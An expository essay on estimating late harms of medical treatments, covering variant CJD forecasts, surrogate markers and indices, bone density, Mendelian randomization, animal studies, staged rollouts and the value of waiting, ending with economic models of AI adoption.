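Mass testing seemed to offer a way to avoid waiting for people to fall ill. In people with variant CJD, abnormal prion protein builds up in the tonsils and appendix, sometimes years before symptoms. Surgeons often remove these organs for other reasons, so laboratories could test thousands of stored samples.

An early report described one positive appendix among 8,318 samples, and the completed survey found three among 11,246. Later surveys put the rate of positive samples between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 2,000. In a population of 60 million, that would be 15,000 to 30,000 people, or roughly 80 to 170 times the number who have had variant CJD.

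These results did not show how many of those people would fall ill, partly because nobody knew how early in the latency the test could detect infection. Ghani and colleagues describe one patient whose appendix tested positive three years before symptoms, and another whose appendix tested negative about ten years before symptoms. They calculated how an initial result of no positives among 3,170 samples, mostly appendixes, would affect the forecast. If the test could detect infection during the last three quarters of the latency, the upper limit would fall from about 140,000 cases to 80,000. If it worked only during the last half, the limit would not change.

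It was also unclear whether a positive sample always meant infection with BSE. Roberts and colleagues point out that laboratories found abnormal protein in appendixes removed before 1980, when nobody had yet documented BSE, and in people born after 1996, when strict controls on beef were in place. Results also depended on the type of test. Researchers found no positives when they screened 85,000 tonsil samples with one method, but when they examined 10,000 of those samples with another, one had a small positive area.

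Adding the single positive appendix to the 2003 forecast made the forecast less certain. The best estimate rose from 40 further deaths to 100, and the range widened from 9–540 to 10–2,600, because the model had to fit both case numbers that suggested a small epidemic and a tissue sample that suggested a large one. It also assumed that the person with the positive appendix would eventually fall ill, which the test could not establish.

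Clarke and Ghani (2005), in *Projections of the future course of the primary vCJD epidemic*, considered two explanations for the mismatch. If most infected people never develop symptoms, there would be few future cases. If people with other genetic types were also susceptible and had yet to fall ill, there could be up to five times as many cases, but even that would not explain why so many samples were positive. The evidence so far fits the first explanation better. Chen and Wang note that abnormal protein was more common in people with one of the other genetic types than in those with the type nearly all patients share, yet doctors have diagnosed no cases in the first group.

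Researchers quickly estimated from the surveys how common the abnormal protein was. To use the protein as a surrogate marker for the disease, they would also have needed to know what share of people who test positive fall ill. They could learn that only by following such people for many years or from experience with a similar disease.

### Longer latency in other genotypes

The genetic types differ at codon 129, a position in the gene for the prion protein. Everyone inherits two copies of the gene, each with either M or V at this position, so a person can be MM, MV or VV. About 40% of British people are MM, but all except one of the patients with a definite diagnosis whom doctors tested were MM. People with MV or VV might be much less susceptible, or they might take longer to fall ill. Kuru, a prion disease that spread through funeral cannibalism in Papua New Guinea, made the second possibility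 plausible. The practice stopped in the 1950s, but the last known victim died in 2009.

Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, allowed for both possibilities. They used the appendix survey and the 171 deaths up to the end of 2009, including some possible cases. They forecast 390 further deaths by 2179, with a 95% range from 84 to 3,000. That upper limit was higher than the one from 2003, although seven more years had passed.

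Most of the increase came from a different source of infection. Three people had caught the disease from blood transfusions, and Garske and Ghani assumed that some of the many apparently infected people might pass it on in the same way. For infections from beef alone, they forecast 100 further deaths, with a range from 11 to 220, so the upper limit was lower than the 540 of 2003. They also divided that forecast by genotype:

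| Genotype | Share of the population | Estimated average latency (95% range) | Further deaths from eating beef (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM | 39% | 11.6 years (10.9–12.2) | 1 (0–6) |
| MV | 50% | 34 years (19–73) | 91 (1–210) |
| VV | 11% | 52 years (26–77) | 7 (0–36) |

People in all three groups had eaten the same beef in the same years, and about 20 years had passed since the peak. For MM people, that was well beyond the average latency, and the uncertainty had almost disappeared. MV people were the largest group, but only one possible case had been found among them. Their average latency might have been 20 years or 70, and having so many people in the group did not make it possible to tell which.

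A second wave has not appeared. The last known British patient, who died in 2016, was MV and had probably been infected more than 25 years earlier. In November 2025, Roberts and colleagues published a new forecast, with a mean of 2.7 further cases, a 48% chance of none and about a 5% chance of ten or more. For people who are not MM, they tried average latencies from 2.5 to 75 years and many levels of susceptibility, and gave the most weight to the combinations that best predicted exactly one case, in 2016. The best fit was an average latency of 30 years and a risk 0.7% as high as for MM people.

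The forecast still depends on the assumed shape of the latency curve. With the thicker-tailed Cauchy curve, the mean rises from 2.7 cases to 6.6, and if doctors also missed four earlier cases, it rises to 17.9. Doctors may well have missed cases, because pathologists now examine the brains of fewer than 10% of people who die with suspected CJD, down from 70% to 80%, and the MV patient's symptoms looked more like those of ordinary CJD. *Variant CJD*, a 2021 review, adds that doctors may not recognise the disease in people over 65, who often have other brain diseases with similar symptoms.

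Even for MM people, the late cases were harder to forecast than the average latency. Roberts and colleagues tested their model by fitting it only to deaths up to the end of 2006, 17 years after the peak of exposure. This gave an average latency of 11.8 years, close to the 12.1 years they obtained from all the data. But the model predicted about 7 deaths between 2007 and 2023, and there were 18.

In the worst case Roberts and colleagues considered plausible, people who are not MM are nearly as susceptible as those who are, but have an average latency of about 45 years. This would lead to 65 more cases, peaking in the early 2030s. The scenario also implies that doctors missed several earlier cases and that five or six new ones would appear between 2024 and 2026. Surveillance up to September 2025 had found no sign of them.

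## Evidence about late harms that does not need a new wait

Researchers tested stored appendixes, hoping to learn about variant CJD before people fell ill. There are several other ways to learn about late harms early, and some work well. They usually rely on long follow-up that has already been done, either of people given a different treatment or of untreated people, and those results may not apply to the new treatment.

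### When an early measurement can replace a late outcome

A surrogate marker is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome because they believe it predicts that outcome. For example, they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes, or tumour size instead of waiting for deaths. But a marker can predict an outcome well and still be useless for judging a treatment, because the treatment may change the marker without changing the outcome. People with grey hair are more likely to die in the next ten years, for instance, but dyeing their hair does not lower that risk.

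Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out a stricter condition. If a treatment has no effect on the marker, it must have no effect on the late outcome either. In practice, this means comparing people who have had the same marker readings up to time t. Their hazard at that time must be the same whether or not they had the treatment:

h(t | marker history, treatment) = h(t | marker history)

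The marker must also carry some information about the outcome:

h(t | marker history) ≠ h(t)

The equation holds only if the marker reflects the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure but also slowly damages the liver. Treated patients will then die more often than untreated patients with the same blood pressure, however well blood pressure predicts strokes.

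A marker can therefore be valid for one treatment and not for another. In Prentice's example, the number of cigarettes people smoke could be a reasonable marker for comparing educational programmes to prevent lung cancer, because such programmes work by getting people to smoke less. But it would be no use for testing a pill to prevent lung cancer in smokers.

Prentice also considers using deaths in the first two years of a trial as a marker for deaths overall. The marker is valid if the treatment has no effect on the death rate after those two years, so anyone who uses early deaths this way assumes there is no late harm.

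The condition is hard to check. A 2024 guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls it conceptually important but of limited use in practice. A study may find no difference in hazard only because it is too small. To check the condition, researchers also need to know the treatment, the marker and the late outcome for the same people, and for a new treatment that means waiting.

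### A heart-rhythm marker that failed

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), a plausible marker failed. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. The trial tested whether suppressing them saved lives. Investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and then randomised the 1,727 whose extra beats had been suppressed, so the marker had improved in every patient before the comparison began.

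After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators stopped giving both drugs.

*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reported the final results: 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but 43 patients on them died this way, compared with 16 on placebo. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths. They found no difference between the groups in non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks, so watching for those would not have given a warning.

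The trial exposed the problem within a year because the drugs killed people quickly. If the extra deaths had begun in the tenth year, nobody could have known for the first nine years that the marker was misleading.

### Combining markers in a surrogate index

One marker seldom captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several, using two sets of data. One is a new trial, in which researchers know who had the treatment and have measured the markers, but the late outcome is still in the future. The other is a set of old records that contain the same markers and the late outcome, but do not show who had the treatment. The method has three steps:

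1. In the old records, researchers fit a formula that predicts the late outcome Y from the markers S and from characteristics X that people had beforehand, such as age. The prediction, E[Y | S, X], is the *surrogate index*.
2. They use the formula to calculate a prediction for each person in the new trial.
3. They subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treated group. The difference is their estimate of the treatment's late effect.

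Suppose old records show that each 10-point rise in blood pressure adds 2 heart attacks per 100 people over ten years, and each one-unit rise in cholesterol adds 3. After six months, a new drug has raised blood pressure by 5 points and lowered cholesterol by one unit. An index based on these records predicts 1 extra heart attack per 100 people from the blood pressure and 3 fewer from the cholesterol, or 2 fewer overall. Now suppose the drug also damages the arteries in some other way, which causes 5 extra heart attacks per 100 people after the sixth year. The true effect is then 3 more heart attacks per 100 people, but the index still predicts 2 fewer.

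Athey and colleagues need three assumptions. People who did and did not get the treatment must be comparable at the start, which randomisation takes care of. The markers must predict the outcome in the same way in the old records as in the new trial (*comparability*). And the treatment must affect the outcome only through the markers (*surrogacy*). If W is the treatment, surrogacy means:

Y ⊥ W | S, X

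The condition is that, among people with the same markers and starting characteristics, treated people do no better or worse later than untreated people. This is essentially Prentice's condition, applied to several markers at once.

Neither set of data contains both the new treatment and the late outcome, and Athey and colleagues prove that researchers cannot test the assumptions in that case. With a million people in the invented trial, the estimates for blood pressure and cholesterol would be very precise, but the prediction would still leave out the damage to the arteries.

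The method did well in a test on a job-training programme in California. Athey and colleagues pretended not to know the long-term results at one site, Riverside, and built an index from the records of three other sites. Their estimate, using only the first six quarters of data, came close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years. Its standard errors were also 35% smaller than those from the nine-year results, although that gain depends on surrogacy being true.

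Athey and colleagues could check the prediction only because the nine years had already passed, so they suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several past studies. Such a library could make it much quicker to judge another job-training programme, but would help less with a treatment unlike those already studied. In their example from online advertising, if past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy, so clicks predicted sales. A misleading advertisement might get just as many clicks without leading to any sales.

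Technology companies run many short experiments and want to know the long-run effects, so they have a strong interest in these methods. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the simplest approach they use, multiplying the short-run effect on some measure by a conversion factor. That may work for an effect that grows or fades regularly. But if a harm has not begun, its short-run effect is zero, and so is any multiple of it. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) instead uses many past experiments, which helps if the new experiment resembles them.

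Other researchers are working on hidden differences between people that affect both the markers and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change to an online service that greatly increases use among loyal customers but slightly reduces it among those already likely to leave. Average use goes up, but more customers leave. This is called the *surrogate paradox*, and a drug could produce it by greatly improving a marker in patients at low risk while making it slightly worse in patients at high risk. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the index to data with hidden differences, but fitting it still requires recorded late outcomes.

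### Bone density, a marker that took twelve years to qualify

Bone density is a marker that works in osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones fragile. Patients care about fractures, but these are infrequent even among people at high risk. According to the think tank IFP's *Proxy Praxis*, trials that count fractures typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants, often last three to five years and can cost over $500 million. Trials that measure changes in bone density need far fewer participants.

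Doctors had used bone density routinely since the 1980s. In 2013 a group of academics founded a project called SABRE to find out whether a treatment's effect on density predicts its effect on fractures. They did not have to run new trials, because nearly every osteoporosis trial had already measured density. The University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development* reports that the final data came from 52 randomised trials with more than 160,000 patients. For spine fractures, and for fractures elsewhere combined, at least one measure of density explained more than 65% of the variation between trials in how well treatment prevented fractures. The relationship was weaker for hip fractures, which are rarer.

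The FDA accepted the marker in December 2025, twelve years after the project began. IFP blames the delay on scattered data, a budget of only about $2 million and a slow review, all of which could have been improved. But the evidence came from trials that had already followed patients until some broke bones, and better organisation would not have shortened that follow-up.

The FDA (2025) approved the change in total hip density over 24 months as a marker for late-stage trials in post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. Fracture trials take two to five years, so the marker reduces the number of patients needed more than it shortens the trial. IFP cites estimates that a density trial would need only 500 to 1,000 patients and take under 18 months, which is shorter than the FDA's 24 months.

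The marker has also failed before. Fluoride increased bone density but did not reduce fractures, because it also made bones more brittle. IFP argues that this was an exception, because nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build or break down bone, while fluoride changes the chemistry of the bone itself. It adds that the animal tests drugs must now pass would have revealed the problem. This is a good reason to trust the marker for drugs that act on those cells, but a drug that worked differently would need its own evidence.

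Even a perfect marker for fractures would not reveal harm elsewhere in the body. Merck spent 12 years developing the osteoporosis drug odanacatib and enrolled more than 16,000 women. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it after an analysis showed an increased risk of stroke. If a similar drug raised the two-year risk of stroke from 1% to 1.5%, a trial would need nearly 8,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, many times more than a bone density trial would enrol.

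Fleming (2013), in *Identifying and Addressing Safety Signals in Clinical Trials*, warns that a company that can use a marker to show its drug works can run a smaller and shorter trial, and so will know less about the drug's harms. Natalizumab first won approval because it reduced relapses of multiple sclerosis over one year, but the risk of brain infection rose sharply after two. For years, regulators approved diabetes drugs based on blood sugar after six months. In 2008, after concerns about heart attacks, the FDA decided to require long-term trials of new diabetes drugs' effects on the heart and blood vessels. Fleming calculates that one such trial would need about 6,000 patients followed for an average of five years.

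### The validation circle and ageing clocks

A marker for late harms needs the same kind of validation as a marker for benefits. To show that a change in the blood during the first year predicts cancer in the fifteenth, researchers need blood tests from the first year and health records from the fifteenth for the same people. If those records exist, the work can be fairly quick, and AI may make it quicker. Otherwise, researchers have to wait for them. IFP thinks that validating a newly discovered marker could take several decades under the current system.

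A new kind of treatment may cause late harm in a way that does not affect the marker. The only direct way to find out is to follow people who have had the treatment, which the marker was supposed to make unnecessary. This problem is greatest for a treatment that works in an entirely new way and smaller for the tenth drug of a familiar type, because researchers can learn from the previous nine.

*Ageing clocks* have the same problem. These are formulas that combine many measurements, often of chemical tags on the DNA in a blood sample, into an estimate of how much someone has aged. Developers fit some clocks to people's calendar age and others to how long people in older studies went on to live. If a drug lowered a clock's reading within a year, the drug's maker might hope that patients would live longer and have fewer diseases of old age.

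A clock fitted to survival is a kind of surrogate index, with death as the late outcome, so it needs the same assumptions. A drug could change the tags on DNA without changing whatever makes old people ill, much as dye changes grey hair. A clock fitted only to calendar age is a weaker guide, because something can change steadily with age and not affect health.

A convincing test of an ageing clock would resemble the one for bone density, with many trials in which researchers measured both the change in the clock and how long people lived. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls ageing the most extreme case of a slow outcome, because showing an effect on death rates would require following many patients for decades. Bone density was the first marker to qualify as a substitute for a clinical outcome under the FDA's formal programme, so no ageing clock had qualified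 before it.

Even a clock that predicted average lifespan well could miss a particular harm. If a drug made most people slightly healthier but caused cancer in 1 in 200 after ten years, the clock's average reading could still improve.

### Using time that has already passed

Sometimes people were exposed to a substance long before anyone thought of using it as a new treatment. If a company wants to use a 40-year-old blood-pressure drug to prevent dementia, it can look at the records of people who took the drug for their blood pressure. Those patients may have been older than the new ones or taken lower doses, but they took the same drug, and some have decades of follow-up. More records would also be very useful here, because the years have already passed.

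Stored samples can save time when researchers want to validate a marker. Suppose a hospital froze blood from 50,000 people in 2000. If somebody discovers a promising marker in 2026, researchers can measure it in the old blood and see at once whether it predicted the donors' illnesses over the past 26 years. The samples can show how the marker relates to illness in people living with the drugs and diets of 2000, but not how a treatment invented in 2026 will affect that relationship or whether it causes harm in some other way.

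Evidence from related drugs can also help, but drugs of the same type may have different harms. Rosiglitazone and pioglitazone belong to the same family of diabetes drugs and both lower blood sugar, but one drug's effect on the heart did not predict the other's. Fleming compares the pooled trials that linked rosiglitazone to extra heart attacks with a large trial of pioglitazone. In that trial, 164 of 2,605 patients on pioglitazone had heart attacks, compared with 202 of 2,633 in the control group, so the risk was about 18% lower with pioglitazone.

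### Gene variants that imitate a drug

Some people inherit a gene variant that does roughly what a drug does, and they have lived with the variant's effects since before birth. A 60-year-old carrier can therefore provide evidence about 60 years of exposure, even if the drug is new. Chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child receives, much as it decides who gets the drug in a randomised trial, so comparing carriers with other people is called *Mendelian randomization*. The article *Mendelian randomization* recommends using this method, together with other evidence, to predict unintended effects of drugs.

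Statins, for example, block an enzyme that the body uses to make cholesterol, and some variants in its gene, *HMGCR*, make the enzyme slightly less active. *Statins and risk of type 2 diabetes* describes a study by Swerdlow and colleagues of 223,463 people. Each copy of one variant lowered LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins are meant to reduce, by an average of 0.06 millimoles per litre. It also raised the risk of type 2 diabetes by 2% and body weight by 0.3 kg.

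A drug has a much larger effect than one copy of the variant, so researchers have to scale the result up. Lowering LDL by a whole unit would take about 16.7 times the effect of one copy. If each step of 0.06 multiplies the risk of diabetes by 1.02, the combined effect is:

1.02^(1/0.06) ≈ 1.39

This would be a 39% increase, the same figure that *PCSK9 genetic variants and risk of type 2 diabetes* quotes for *HMGCR* variants, with an uncertainty range from 12% to 73%. In randomised trials, statins raised the odds of diabetes by about 12%. The genetic estimate was therefore in the right direction but probably too large, perhaps because carriers have had lower cholesterol all their lives, while trial patients took statins for only part of theirs.

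The same study examined *PCSK9*, the target of a newer group of cholesterol drugs. Variants that reduce its activity raised the odds of diabetes by an estimated 29% for each unit of LDL reduction. Doctors therefore have a reason to watch for diabetes in long-term users of these drugs, although the result does not show how large the increase would be or when it would begin.

Statins also show that a surrogate marker for a drug's benefit can miss its harms. LDL cholesterol is a useful marker for a statin's effect on heart disease, but *Human genetics suggests differing causal pathways from HMGCR inhibition* finds evidence that statins affect diabetes by a different route. A patient's cholesterol reading could therefore look good while their risk of diabetes was rising.

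Genetic studies can also provide reassurance. *A Mendelian Randomization Approach Using 3-HMG-Coenzyme-A Reductase Gene Variation* covered 53,385 people, found the link with diabetes again and found no strong link with the other diseases it examined. But such variants have weak effects, so a study of that size could miss a serious harm. Suppose lowering LDL by one unit in this way raised the risk of some cancer by half. One copy of a variant as weak as the one above would raise it by only about 2.5%. If 1 in 100 people normally get this cancer, researchers would need about 2.6 million people with an extra copy, and as many without, for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Studying enormous numbers of people would help in this case, because the carriers have already lived through the years in which the late harm would appear.

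Mendelian randomization has other limits. A variant can mimic a drug's effect on its target, but not its effects on other proteins or what happens if the drug builds up in the liver. The body may also adapt to a small change present since before birth, but not to a large one that begins at 60. And a variant may affect health in ways unrelated to the drug's target. *Causal inference in health and disease* explains that researchers reduce this last risk by choosing variants close to the gene for the target.

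A treatment with a new mechanism may have no natural equivalent. For example, nobody inherits a genetic variant that mimics a synthetic particle lodged in the lungs, or a gene that doctors insert into the liver in middle age. There may also be no old cohort or related drug to study. A long record would be most valuable for these treatments, but it has to come from the first people who take them.

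### Treating people of many ages at once

Results from treating people of every age from 20 to 80 for one year can't be pieced together to show the effects of lifelong treatment, because everyone in the study has only one year of exposure. The results show how 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds respond to their first year of treatment, but not what happens to someone who starts at 20 and is still being treated at 70.

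Peto, Roe and colleagues (1975), in *Cancer and ageing in mice and men*, separated the effects of age and length of exposure in an experiment on 950 mice. They regularly painted the mice's skin with benzo(a)pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke, starting at one of four ages. The table shows how many weeks of painting passed before a given share of the mice developed a large skin tumour, after allowing for deaths from other causes.

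| Age when painting began | 1% of mice had a tumour after | 33% after | 67% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 44 weeks | 64 weeks | 74 weeks |
| 25 weeks | 46 weeks | 64 weeks | 74 weeks |
| 40 weeks | 44 weeks | 68 weeks | 78 weeks |
| 55 weeks | 44 weeks | 66 weeks | 78 weeks |

The rows are almost identical, so the age of the mice made hardly any difference. Apart from one tumour that may have been unrelated to the chemical, no mouse developed a large tumour before the 40th week of painting. If researchers had started painting mice of all four ages on the same day and stopped after 39 weeks, they would probably have concluded that the chemical was safe, despite having results for mice of almost every adult age.

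Smokers show a similar pattern. In an earlier study that Peto and colleagues cite, lung cancer killed 251 per 100,000 male smokers aged 55 to 64 each year among those who had started smoking before age 15, and 53 per 100,000 among those who had started after 25. The men were about the same age, but the first group had smoked for roughly 15 years longer.

Including people of many ages is still worthwhile because some harms depend on age, such as cancers caused by a treatment that affects a late step in cancer development. *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, a follow-up to the 1975 experiment, found that age did affect the processes that help already altered cells grow into tumours.

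But studying people of different ages together cannot reveal a harm that appears only years after an early exposure. A 1950 study that gave DES to pregnant women and teenage girls would have included fetuses and 15-year-olds, but no 15-year-olds whose mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them. The cancers appeared in girls with that earlier exposure.

### Animals, higher doses and simulation

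Each of the remaining shortcuts depends on an assumption that connects the experiment to patients. An experiment can cover most of a mouse's two- or three-year life, but researchers have to assume that the harm develops the same way in people and that they can convert mouse time into human time. This can work for a well-understood disease. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and Teslo credits this model for the high success rate of late-stage osteoporosis trials, about 84% compared with 58% for drugs in general. But researchers know that the rats are a good guide because they have compared results in rats with results in women.

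Higher doses can produce more cases, but not necessarily sooner than the minimum latency. In *The Effect Both of Time and Dose Applied on Tumour Incidence Rate*, Lee and O'Neill (1971) painted about 2,000 mice with different amounts of benzo(a)pyrene. The tumour rate rose with the square of the dose, so doubling the dose quadrupled the rate. In one of their two experiments, a formula in which no tumours appear for the first 18 weeks fitted the results well across an eightfold range of doses. To apply such results to patients, researchers must also assume that the same rule holds at much lower doses. Under the square rule, a hundredth of the dose would produce a ten-thousandth of the tumour rate. Under the power of about 1.5 that Lee and O'Neill found for tobacco smoke condensate, it would produce a thousandth.

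A computer can simulate ten years of treatment in an afternoon, but it needs rules for what the treatment does to the body in each year. Programmers can base these rules on known biology and experience with other treatments, but they have to assume that nothing important is missing. If they leave out the process by which a drug causes cancer, the simulation could show no extra cases even if a billion simulated patients took the drug for 50 years.

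## Treating many people before late harms can be known

Treatment does not necessarily have to wait the years it takes to learn about late harms. The decision about how many people to treat during those years depends on what the treatment does for them in that time.

A one-off treatment might harm nobody for ten years and then give 1 in 1,000 patients a serious illness in each of the next ten years, or about 1% in all. If 100 million people received the treatment in the first year, about a million would get the illness, and it would be too late to prevent the remaining cases once the first ones appeared. If 100,000 people received it first and everyone else waited, about 1,000 would get the illness.

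Researchers would detect the harm almost as soon in the smaller group. Suppose 1 in 1,000 untreated people also get the illness each year, and researchers compare the 100,000 patients with 100,000 similar untreated people. In the eleventh year they should find about 200 cases among the patients and 100 among the untreated, while chance would typically produce a difference of about 17. A little over three months into that year, the excess would already be three times the typical chance difference for that period. Treating 100 million people would bring the discovery forward by about three months at most and would cause 999,000 more cases.

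A more common illness requires a larger early group. If 1 in 100 untreated people got it each year, researchers would need nearly two years to detect the excess in 100,000 patients, but only about ten weeks in a million. The excess would also be just 10% of the background cases, and bias could easily produce a difference that small, so researchers should assign people to the early and comparison groups at random. After mass treatment, too few untreated people may remain for a fair comparison.

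Treating an early group of 100,000 people could not establish a late harm that affects 1 person in 100,000. In a population of 100 million, it would affect about 1,000 people. Many patients would accept that risk from a drug that saves lives, but probably not from one that removes wrinkles.

### When delay costs more lives than the harm

Suppose the treatment also saves the lives of 2% of patients within ten years. Treating all 100 million at once saves 2 million people. If 99.9 million of them wait instead, the treatment would have saved about 1,998,000 people who die, and 999,000 avoid the late illness. Even if that illness is always fatal, waiting leads to twice as many deaths as it prevents, and those deaths come sooner than deaths from the illness would.

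At the start, nobody knows whether the late harm exists. Let q be the probability that it does, H the share of patients it would kill, and B the share the treatment would save during the wait. Treating people now saves more lives if:

B > q × H

This calculation counts all deaths equally and assumes that everyone can have the treatment after the wait if it proves safe. If the treatment would save 2% of patients during the wait and has a 10% chance of causing late harm, that harm would have to kill more than 20% of patients to justify waiting. If the treatment would save only 1 in 10,000 during the wait, with the same 10% chance of late harm, a harm that killed more than 1 in 1,000 would be enough.

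People who die during a delay are easy to overlook because their families seldom learn that an unapproved treatment would have saved them. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* gives an example in which the standard treatment cures 34% of patients and a new one is expected to cure 39%, although it could turn out to be worse. For every 1,000 patients who stay on the standard treatment while research continues, 50 fewer are expected to be cured. The article argues that regulators can reasonably take more risk when existing treatments have failed patients, and should ask those patients how much risk is acceptable.

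### A dying patient and a healthy 20-year-old

If a cancer kills nearly everyone within two years and a new cell therapy lets 30% of patients live for ten, a harm that begins in year ten can affect only that 30%. Even if the harm eventually killed half of them, they would have gained at least eight years. If doctors waited ten years before offering the therapy, almost every current patient would lose their only chance of living longer.

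A healthy 20-year-old considering a permanent gene edit to prevent heart attacks, by contrast, has good reason to wait. Heart attacks rarely kill people in their twenties, so suppose the edit would save 1 person in 10,000 over the next ten years. If there is a 5% chance that it causes a fatal cancer in 1% of people, the expected deaths are 5 in 10,000. Waiting until 30 gives up very little, because most of the benefit would come after 50.

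The same edit might be a good choice for a 70-year-old with heart disease, who could benefit immediately and has fewer years in which a late harm could appear. But a treatment that affects a late step in cancer development is more dangerous for older patients.

Waiting ten years would not resolve the uncertainty about late harms for the 20-year-old either. By then, results from people treated early would cover the first decade after the edit, but the 20-year-old would be 30 and could live with it for another 50 years.

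### When patients can stop

Patients can stop taking a daily tablet, but that may not remove the risk. Stopping would remove it if the drug speeds up only the final step towards cancer, but not if the drug has already caused the first step. If the drug lingers in the body as dioxin does, stopping would not remove the risk for years.

The table compares three ways of introducing a daily version of the invented treatment. It assumes that researchers need the first six months of the eleventh year to establish the harm and get everyone to stop treatment, and that the treatment saves 0.2% of patients in each of the first ten years.

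| Plan | Late cases if stopping removes the risk | Late cases if stopping makes no difference | Lives saved by the end of year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all 100 million at once | 50,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Treat 100,000, then the rest five years later | 50 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Treat 100,000, then the rest only if no harm has appeared by the middle of year 11 | 50 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

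If stopping treatment removes the risk, treating an early group five years before everyone else prevents nearly all the late cases, and even a one-year lead would be enough. If stopping makes no difference, the lead must be longer than the latency to prevent them. A five-year lead then results in about a million more deaths in the first decade and prevents none of the late cases. It would still protect most people from harms that appear within five years, which may be reason enough to have one. But for a permanent treatment, a moderate delay can lose many of the lives that a longer wait would lose, while providing little of the protection.

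### Keeping an early group ahead

In a staged release, an early group starts treatment several years before most patients, and others join as researchers follow that group for longer. The sickest patients have the most to gain, which is a reason to start with them, but they provide poor evidence about late harms because many will die of something else first. If a harm takes ten years to appear and only 30% of these patients live that long, an early group of 100,000 will have shrunk to 30,000 by then. Researchers therefore also need healthier volunteers, who gain less from the treatment and take on a risk largely for the benefit of others.

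If the treatment clearly works, people in the comparison group will want it, and once they have it, researchers lose the comparison just when it might reveal a late harm. Researchers could still compare people who started treatment at different times, since those who started earlier would reach year ten first.

Health services already face versions of this choice. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* compares approving a treatment while research continues with offering it only within research until the results are in. Restricting it to research may be better when a large upfront cost cannot be recovered, when patients with a chronic disease can safely start later, or when approval would be hard to reverse. However, patients outside the research receive a worse treatment in the meantime.

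### The value of waiting

In the 1970s, economists explained why it can be better to postpone an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk, because they leave out the chance to learn more before deciding.

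Suppose a permanent treatment saves 1 life per 1,000 patients in the first decade. After that, there is a 90% chance that it saves another 20 and a 10% chance that it costs 50. The expected results per 1,000 patients are:

- Treat now: 1 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 14 lives saved
- Treat in ten years, having learned nothing: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13
- Wait ten years, find out, and treat only if it is safe: 0.9 × 20 = 18

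Someone who ignores the chance to learn will compare the 14 lives saved by treating everyone now with the 13 saved by waiting, and will treat everyone now. But waiting would save 18 lives if they used what they learned, four more than treating everyone now. Arrow and Fisher called the difference between 18 and 13 the *quasi-option value*, the value of being able to use later information.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) analyses a model with the same structure, in which acting now is right when the immediate benefit is greater than the probability of the bad outcome times its harm, the same rule as B > q × H. Here the benefit is 1 and the expected harm is 5, so it is better to wait. If the treatment saved 20 people per 1,000 in the first decade, treating now would save 33 and waiting would still save 18. An irreversible choice can therefore be the right one, as Arrow and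 Fisher accepted.

Waiting has this value only if somebody learns something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann argue that researchers can often study the value of a wilderness without building on it, but nobody can directly observe what a new treatment does after ten years unless some people take it. If everyone waits, they suffer the full harm of the delay and know hardly any more at the end. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for some development is stronger when only development can provide the information. How many people to treat early depends on how quickly treating more of them stops adding information. In the rollout example, treating a thousandth of the population provides nearly all of it.

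A patient can sometimes learn by waiting. *A Decision Rule for Determining the Optimal Transplant Listing Window* applies similar reasoning to heart patients who may need a transplant. Their doctors can watch how the illness develops before committing them to an irreversible operation. But a healthy person who puts off a gene edit can learn about its late effects only from people who had it earlier.

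### Learning from use and learning from time

Economists who study how fast society should adopt AI disagree, partly because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend gradual adoption. In their model, people learn about a possible disaster as time passes, no matter how widely they use the technology, and they may be unable to reverse some uses.

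Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that wider use makes a harm more likely to be discovered. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but may also do damage of 3. Using it for a single period is worthwhile only if the probability of damage is below a third. If full use in the first period reveals any damage, and people can then stop, the technology is worth trying as long as that probability is below a half (ignoring any preference for earlier benefits). Fast adoption can therefore be best even when the expected damage from a single period of use exceeds the benefit.

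Treating more people can help reveal harms that appear early. But if a harm takes ten years to appear, wider use in the first nine years cannot reveal it, and if the exposure is permanent, wider use commits more people to the risk.

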